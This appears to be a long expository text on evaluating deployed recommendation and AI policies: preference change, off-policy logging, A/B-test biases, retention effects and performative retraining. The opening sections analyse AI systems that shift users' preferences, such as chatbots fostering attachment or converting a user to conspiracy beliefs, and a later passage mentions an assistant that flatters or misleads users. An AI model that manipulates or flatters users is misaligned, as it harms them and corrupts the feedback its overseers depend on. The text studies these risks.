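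Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can change what people want from it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 participants, in which researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health did not measurably improve. A company that judged these chatbots by return visits might therefore reach a different conclusion from one that asked people how much they enjoyed the conversations.

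### Whose preferences count?

If a policy changes what someone wants, an evaluator has to decide whether to judge the policy by the person's old preferences or the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. An ordinary decision problem has one reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The paper uses R_θ instead, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation.

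In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob objects, and scores being shown such material at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores it at +100. If doing nothing counts as zero for the original Bob, and we score each step by his preferences at the time, showing him the material at every one of H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1).

The total is zero over two steps and positive over three or more. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, and his later ratings will be sincerely positive. The resulting policy depends on whose preferences count.

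| Preferences that count | Best policy for Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences at each moment | Convert him, if there are at least three steps | Rewards the system for changing him |
| His final preferences | Convert him, even if there is only one step | Ignores his original objection |
| His initial preferences | Leave him alone | If he starts as a believer, keeps him one |
| All the preferences he could come to have | Leave him alone | May rule out almost any useful action |

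The first three rows resemble existing methods. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks score each moment by the user's preferences at that moment. Standard RLHF is closer to using final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Training a reward model once and then optimising a chatbot against it over long conversations would resemble using initial preferences.

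Judging a system by users' initial preferences can still lead it to change those users, even though the system scores no higher for making Bob easier to please. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. A system that optimizes for this ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it, although by then he dislikes the life.

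Planning only a short way ahead would protect Bob, because converting him doesn't increase the total reward within two steps. But it encourages another kind of influence, clickbait, which gets more clicks today and makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. Only a system that plans further ahead will account for that loss of trust, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

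Under the rule in the last row of the table, a policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. A system could still influence people, but only in ways that all their possible selves would accept. The original Bob and the believer disagree completely, so only inaction passes. The same could happen with a tutor whose student hates practising the violin now but would come to love it.

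The same mathematics can describe the influence of a tutor and that of a conspiracy site. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can keep every number in Bob's example and change the story so that the influence seems desirable. Someone has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate, and ratings from before or after the change do not settle that question. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct rule exists, but they note that people often manage to help one another acceptably without one.

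## Which experiments separate a policy's quality from its feedback effects?

It is often unclear from an ordinary log whether a good result came from the policy's decisions or from the circumstances in which it made them. Assigning each user's action at random removes much of this doubt, because the users who got one action then resemble those who got another, and any difference in their outcomes must come from the action or from luck. The system should record the probability it gave the chosen action at each decision, because anyone who reconstructs that probability later may be using a different version of the policy.

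### How much to randomise

The best exploration rates depend on how the log will be used. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* derives the rates that minimise the error of an inverse propensity estimate for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user plays a recommended song. These rates depend on what the designer knows in advance.

| What the designer knows | Best logging policy |
|---|---|
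| The target policy and the success rates | The target policy, tilted towards actions that succeed more often |
| Only the target policy | The target policy itself |
| Only the success rates | Every action, with more successful ones more often |
| Neither | Every action equally often |

In the last three rows, "best" means having the smallest error in the worst case. In the first row, the logging probability of each action is proportional to

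π(a | s) × √r(s, a),

where π is the target policy and r(s, a) the action's success rate. Suppose one recommendation succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the target policy picks the better one only 10% of the time. The best logging policy picks it 25% of the time. The estimate then has about 24% less variance than one from running the target policy, and 30% of recommendations succeed during the logging period instead of 18%.

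The best logging policy favours successful actions only under plain weighting, where failures add nothing to the total and successes cause most of the noise. With a doubly robust estimate and an accurate reward model, the noise depends on how unpredictable each action's outcome is. Actions that succeed 90% and 10% of the time have equally unpredictable outcomes, so the best logging policy would be the target policy itself.

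Often a company knows only that it will evaluate one of several candidates. The formula then uses the square root of the average of π(a | s)² across the candidates. Suppose two candidates are equally likely and all success rates are equal. Both candidates pick action X half the time, and the rest of the time one picks Y and the other picks Z. The best logging policy picks X 41% of the time and Y and Z 29% each. Averaging the candidates would give 50%, 25% and 25%, which would collect too little data on Y and Z.

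The success rates are usually estimates from a model with errors of its own. The paper recommends moving each estimate part of the way towards the average for that situation. The fraction of the distance to move is the error variance divided by the total variance of the estimates, so if half of the variance is error, each estimate moves halfway. The designer should calculate this fraction on data that the model was not fitted to, because the model looks more accurate than it is on the data it was fitted to.

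Exploring every action equally often can reduce a policy's performance and still provide little data on each action. Suppose a music service has 1,000 items, and users play 30% of its usual recommendations but only 2% of random ones. If the service recommends a random item on 5% of visits, the overall play rate falls from 30% to 28.6%, yet each item is randomly recommended only once in 20,000 visits on average.

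Exploring only among plausible items requires far less data than exploring among all items. In one of the paper's simulations, with 10,000 items, 1,000 records from a policy that chose among the ten most promising items gave an estimate as accurate as 100,000 records from a policy that chose among all of them. The target policy also used ten top items, which favours the narrower log. A narrow log would be useless for evaluating a later policy that recommends items outside the ten.

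Sometimes the logging policies already exist and the only decision is how much data to collect from each. In *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, Biswas and Zhu (2026) collect each new record from the policy that most reduces the largest variance among the target policies per unit of cost. Only the combined data need to overlap with the target policies. If one clinic texts all its patients and another telephones all of theirs, neither log alone is enough to evaluate a policy that uses both methods, but the two together are, provided that the clinics' patients are alike.

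### What a test on a few users can miss

Each user in an A/B test keeps the same policy throughout, so the comparison includes effects that build up over many visits. A randomised holdout continues the comparison after launch by keeping a small random group on the old policy.

Both designs assume that a user's outcome doesn't depend on which policy other users get. Statisticians call such dependence interference. Suppose 3,000 drivers are leaving a concert. The main road takes 30 minutes, and a side road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If a navigation app sends 1% of the drivers down the side road as a test, they save nearly 20 minutes. That estimate is correct for 30 drivers, but if the app then sends all 3,000 that way, the trip takes 40 minutes.

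A small test can also make a new policy look too weak. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) explain that the old model has shaped the data used to train and test the new one. They report that tests often favour the model with most of the traffic, so a company may reject a model that would do better if everyone used it.

### Test arms that learn from each other

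The two arms of an A/B test often train on the same pool of data, so each policy benefits from what the other one tried. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They studied an experiment on a recommender system with millions of users, in which some countries got an algorithm that promoted recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, those with tastes more similar to the treated countries' also watched or read more new content. The shared system probably learned from the treated countries' data which new items were good. The analysis compares countries before and during the test, so it does not prove this explanation.

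Symbiosis bias can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a website has two headlines with click rates of 50% and 70%. A greedy algorithm running alone settles on the better headline in 80% of runs, so its click rate averages 66%. A second algorithm always finds the better headline but keeps choosing at random on 10% of visits, so it averages 69%. If the two share data, the greedy algorithm learns from the second one's exploration and gets 70%. It then wins the test by one point, although it would do three points worse than the second algorithm if each ran alone.

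Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that this reversal occurs when the worse algorithm explores too little, but not when it explores too much. They suggest checking for a reversal by gradually giving the apparent winner more traffic. If overall performance falls as its share grows, the apparent winner was probably relying on the other algorithm's exploration. In the headline example, performance might not fall until that share is large, because even a small exploring group can supply enough data for both algorithms.

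Shared data can also mislead a model about cause and effect. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which policy B uses a user characteristic that policy A ignores. B's choices depend on that characteristic, so when A trains on B's records, it can mistake the characteristic's effect on outcomes for the effect of B's choices. The error lasted throughout the test. Training each policy only on its own records removed the error but left each with less data.

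### Separate data, clusters and switchbacks

One possible remedy is to give each arm its own training data, but a policy tested on 1% of users would then be compared with one that learns from 99 times as much data. Brennan and colleagues describe a fix that gives the old policy an equally small arm with its own data and leaves all other users out of the comparison. Both policies are then weaker than they would be at full scale, and one may be weakened more than the other.

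*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of sharing data at Dable, a Korean company that bids for advertising space. A bidder gets a training record only when it wins an auction, so each model's choice of advert and price determines what it can learn. A new model first handled all the traffic for two days, which gave a reference version trained only on its own data. The old and new models then split the traffic for two days. Finally, the reference and four versions trained on data from the split each handled 20% of the traffic for three days. The four versions were meant to match the reference rather than beat it.

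| Training data | Cost per click (local currency) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, own data at full traffic | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
| All shared data | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| Own data from the split | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Shared data, without the old model's higher bids | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |
| Shared data, filtered by both advert and bid | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 |

The filters drop the old model's records where the new model would have acted too differently from the old one. Both filtered versions came closer to the reference than the unfiltered ones, but the intervals are wide and the test covered a single advertiser. The reference version trained on different days from the others, so changes in the market may explain part of the gap. In the paper's simulation, where the right answer was known, using separate data removed most of the distortion. The strictest advert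 filter did slightly better, while keeping only about a fifth of the old model's records.

Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups, such as cities or countries, to one policy. In the simplest version of Brennan and colleagues' model, each policy's data help both policies equally. Clustering then multiplies the bias by the share of learning that crosses between clusters, while keeping each policy's data separate halves it. If an ordinary test were wrong by 4 points and 30% of the learning crossed between clusters, the error would be 1.2 points with clustering and 2 points with separate data.

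Assigning whole clusters makes the estimate less precise than assigning individual users. Suppose a test has 20 cities with 1,000 users each, and 1% of the variation in outcomes is between cities. The estimate's variance is then about 11 times what it would be if the company had assigned users individually, so the 20,000 users provide about as much information as 1,800 would.

Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by a factor of nearly ten. Clustering reduced the bias less than separate data did, and the most effective design at the main setting divided both users and items between the arms. However, separating the data or dividing the items sometimes created a new bias in the opposite direction, which clustering did not, because each algorithm had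 less data or fewer items to work with.

A switchback test puts everyone under the same policy at any given time and alternates between two policies. This suits the navigation app, because all the drivers on the road together are under one policy. The main weakness is carryover, since a user may see a product recommended under one policy and buy it after the switch to the other. Demand may also change between periods for reasons unrelated to the policies.

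Carryover is severe when people adapt slowly. Suppose the population moves 25% of the way towards its eventual behaviour in each period, as in the earlier example. If the policies alternate every period, the measured behavioural difference between them is only 14% of its true size. Keeping each policy for eight periods and measuring only the last one raises this to 82%. No schedule works if the effects are permanent, as with the robot's worn motors.

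### Effects that take months to appear

Users may try a new feature because it is new and then lose interest, or dislike a change until they get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which draws on experiments at Microsoft, recommends checking whether the measured effect changes during the test. If it does, the company should usually keep the test running until the effect settles. If the effect is still changing gradually, an analyst can extrapolate the trend, though seasonal changes can look like users learning.

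A long test can still mislead if it measures only the users who remain. Suppose two policies earn the same amount per active user each month, but the first loses 5% of its users a month and the second loses 10%. Users stay for an average of 20 months under the first policy and 10 under the second, so the second earns half as much from each user in total. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Wang and Tonon, 2026) estimates the change in users' remaining value separately from the long-term effect on activity. It combines results from several cohorts to get both estimates from a short test.

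Even measuring departures directly may not be enough when some kinds of user leave faster than others. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) warns that a better result in an A/B test can come before a long-run decline. Suppose 300 casual users and 100 loyal ones join a service each month. A new policy lowers the monthly departure rate from 50% to 40% for casual users but raises it from 5% to 6% for loyal ones.

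| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Departures in the first month | 400 | 360 |
| Casual users in the long run | 600 | 750 |
| Loyal users in the long run | 2,000 | 1,667 |
| All users in the long run | 2,600 | 2,417 |

The test shows fewer departures, yet the service eventually has 7% fewer users, because each loyal user it loses would have stayed much longer.

A long-run holdout can reveal such effects if the company follows everyone originally assigned, including those who leave, and also assigns new arrivals at random. With a million users, a 1% holdout can estimate a rate near 30% to within about 0.9 percentage points. But the company must decide how to maintain the old policy. If the company never retrains it, the old policy becomes outdated. If the company retrains it on everyone's data, the old policy absorbs what the new one has learned, and if the company uses only the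 holdout's data, there is very little to train on. A holdout also can't measure effects that reach everyone, such as a change in what creators choose to publish.

### Deploying several models to learn the response

An A/B test compares two policies, but a developer looking for a performatively optimal model needs to know how the data would change under models that nobody has deployed. One deployment shows the distribution map at only one point, so the developer has to vary the deployed model.

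*Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with employers who hire everyone scoring above a cutoff on a skills test. Workers decide whether to acquire the skill by comparing its cost with how much it improves their chance of being hired. In this example, the skill raises the chance of passing by 50 percentage points when the cutoff is 0.5, and by 32 points when the cutoff is 0.2, which most people pass, or 0.8, which few do.

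With a cutoff of 0.5, workers acquire the skill if it costs them less than 50. If 60% do so, the employer learns that 60% of workers have costs below 50, but not how many have costs below 32. Suppose it then tries a cutoff of 0.2, at which workers acquire the skill if it costs them less than 32, and 40% do so. It can now predict that a cutoff of 0.8 would also give 40%, because the incentive is the same. Each new cutoff with a different incentive adds a point to the estimated distribution of costs.

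This prediction assumes that the cutoff affects only whether workers acquire the skill, and that skilled workers' scores stay the same. If a high cutoff led people to pay for coaching that raised their scores without improving their skill, the prediction would be wrong. Bracale and colleagues also discuss searching for the best model without modelling the response, but this search is slow and gets harder as the number of parameters grows.

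### Confidence intervals across rounds of retraining

Sampling error is harder to assess when each model affects the data used to train the next. If chance makes this month's lending model slightly too strict, a different group of people applies next month, and the next model learns from that group. Gao, Wen and colleagues derive confidence intervals that account for this dependence in a later, extended version of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li et al., 2025).

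Let G(θ) be the model that retraining would produce with unlimited data from deploying θ. Starting from the same model, let θ_t be the model after t rounds with unlimited data, and θ̂_t the model that the developer actually gets with n records per round. The error after the next round is

θ̂_{t+1} − θ_{t+1} = [θ̂_{t+1} − G(θ̂_t)] + [G(θ̂_t) − G(θ_t)].

The first bracket is the new round's sampling error, and the second is what remains of the errors from earlier rounds. For large samples, the covariance matrix V_t of the error, multiplied by n, follows the recursion

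V_{t+1} = ∇G V_t ∇Gᵀ + Σ_t,

where Σ_t comes from the new round's sampling error and ∇G measures how much a small change in the current model changes the next one. For a model with one parameter, this is V_{t+1} = g²V_t + σ². If g and σ² stay the same, V settles at σ²/(1 − g²).

An ordinary confidence interval uses only σ². With g = 0.57, the true standard error is about 22% larger than the ordinary one, so a 95% interval should contain the true value only about 89% of the time. In Gao and colleagues' simulation with feedback of this strength, the ordinary interval contained the true value 88.8% of the time, and their corrected interval did so 94.7% of the time.

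To estimate ∇G, a developer needs to know how the data would change if the deployed model changed slightly. Gao and colleagues use policy perturbation, deploying the model alongside copies that each have one parameter shifted by a small amount η. Li and colleagues give the example of charging slightly different prices in different local markets.

The developer uses the extra data to estimate the distributional score, ∂ log p(z; θ)/∂θ, which measures how quickly a record z becomes more or less likely as θ changes. Score matching fits a function s(z, θ) to this unknown score by minimising the average squared difference. Expanding the square leaves one term that involves the unknown score, and for a single parameter that term equals

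E[score × s] = d/dθ E[s] − E[∂s/∂θ].

The last part needs only data from the current model. The developer estimates d/dθ E[s] by dividing the difference in the average of s between the altered model and the current one by η. If η is too small, sampling noise hides the difference. If it is too large, the comparison no longer measures the effect of a small change. To estimate g, the developer multiplies the fitted score by the slope of the loss, averages the product, and divides that average by minus the curvature of the loss.

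Gao and colleagues tested the method in four settings, with 10,000 repetitions each. The table shows how often intervals intended to have 95% coverage contained the performatively stable model.

| Setting | Strength of feedback (size of ∇G) | Model trained once | Retrained, ordinary interval | Retrained, corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lending, weak feedback | 0.01 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
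| Simulated lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Help for students, partly simulated | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language-model routing | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The model trained once does badly because its interval describes the result of one round of training, which may be far from the stable model. The intervals after retraining include an allowance for the remaining distance to the stable model, so several have coverage above 95%.

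In the routing test, a small model called a router decided whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, should answer each question in a fast or a slow mode. The router chose a mode for each of five candidate answers to a question, then learned to predict which mode had produced the best one. Its choices therefore affected its own training data. This feedback was weak, with the router choosing the slow mode for 53% of answers at the stable point, up from 50% at the start. After many rounds of retraining, the ordinary interval was nearly as good as the corrected one, so the low coverage of 84.9% came from stopping after one round.

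The results suggest that a developer should measure how strong the feedback is before deciding whether the correction is worthwhile. Perturbing each parameter separately is practical for a router with five parameters but not for a language model with billions. The intervals also describe the model's parameters, not how well the model serves people.

### Outcomes outside the loop

Randomisation does not help if the outcome measure is wrong. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a test during which a bug made a search engine's results much worse. Distinct queries per user rose sharply because people had to search more often to find what they wanted. A company that treated queries as a sign of interest would have counted the bug as an improvement.

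An evaluator should therefore include at least one outcome that the policy was not trained on and whose recording it does not control. The travel assistant could mislead users or choose when to ask for ratings, so the company could check airline records to see whether the bookings exist. The company could also survey a random sample of all users a month later, including those who never left a rating. Some may not answer, but the assistant would not decide who gets asked. A company that relies on A/B tests of users' immediate reactions can approve a version that flatters them, as the GPT-4o update showed.

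If the company uses such a measure to choose among many versions, the winner's curse applies to that measure too. The company can avoid this by keeping one measure for a final check, as long as a bad result on that check can stop the release.

### Limits on withholding or randomising a policy

Some informative experiments would be wrong to run. A hospital should not withhold a treatment known to work just to measure how much a prediction model contributes, and a lender is usually not allowed to set interest rates at random. Even a legal experiment gives some people worse service. Oh and colleagues limited their test to one advertiser because the design fixed each version's share of the traffic, regardless of how much money that version lost.

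Randomising only close decisions reduces the harm. A lender could approve a random few of the applicants just below its cutoff and see whether they repay. This would limit its losses, but it would learn little about applicants far below the cutoff. A hospital group that cannot introduce a new system everywhere at once can randomise the order in which its hospitals receive it. The hospitals still waiting then serve as a comparison group, and randomising the order does not lengthen the hospitals' average wait for the system.

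Long-run holdouts are harder to justify as evidence accumulates. At the start, nobody may know which policy is better, so neither group is clearly worse off. If the new policy turns out to prevent deaths, keeping the holdout on the old one for another year would cause avoidable deaths, and the effects after that year would still be unknown. The organisation should decide in advance what evidence would end the holdout, and use confidence sequences if it plans to check the results repeatedly.
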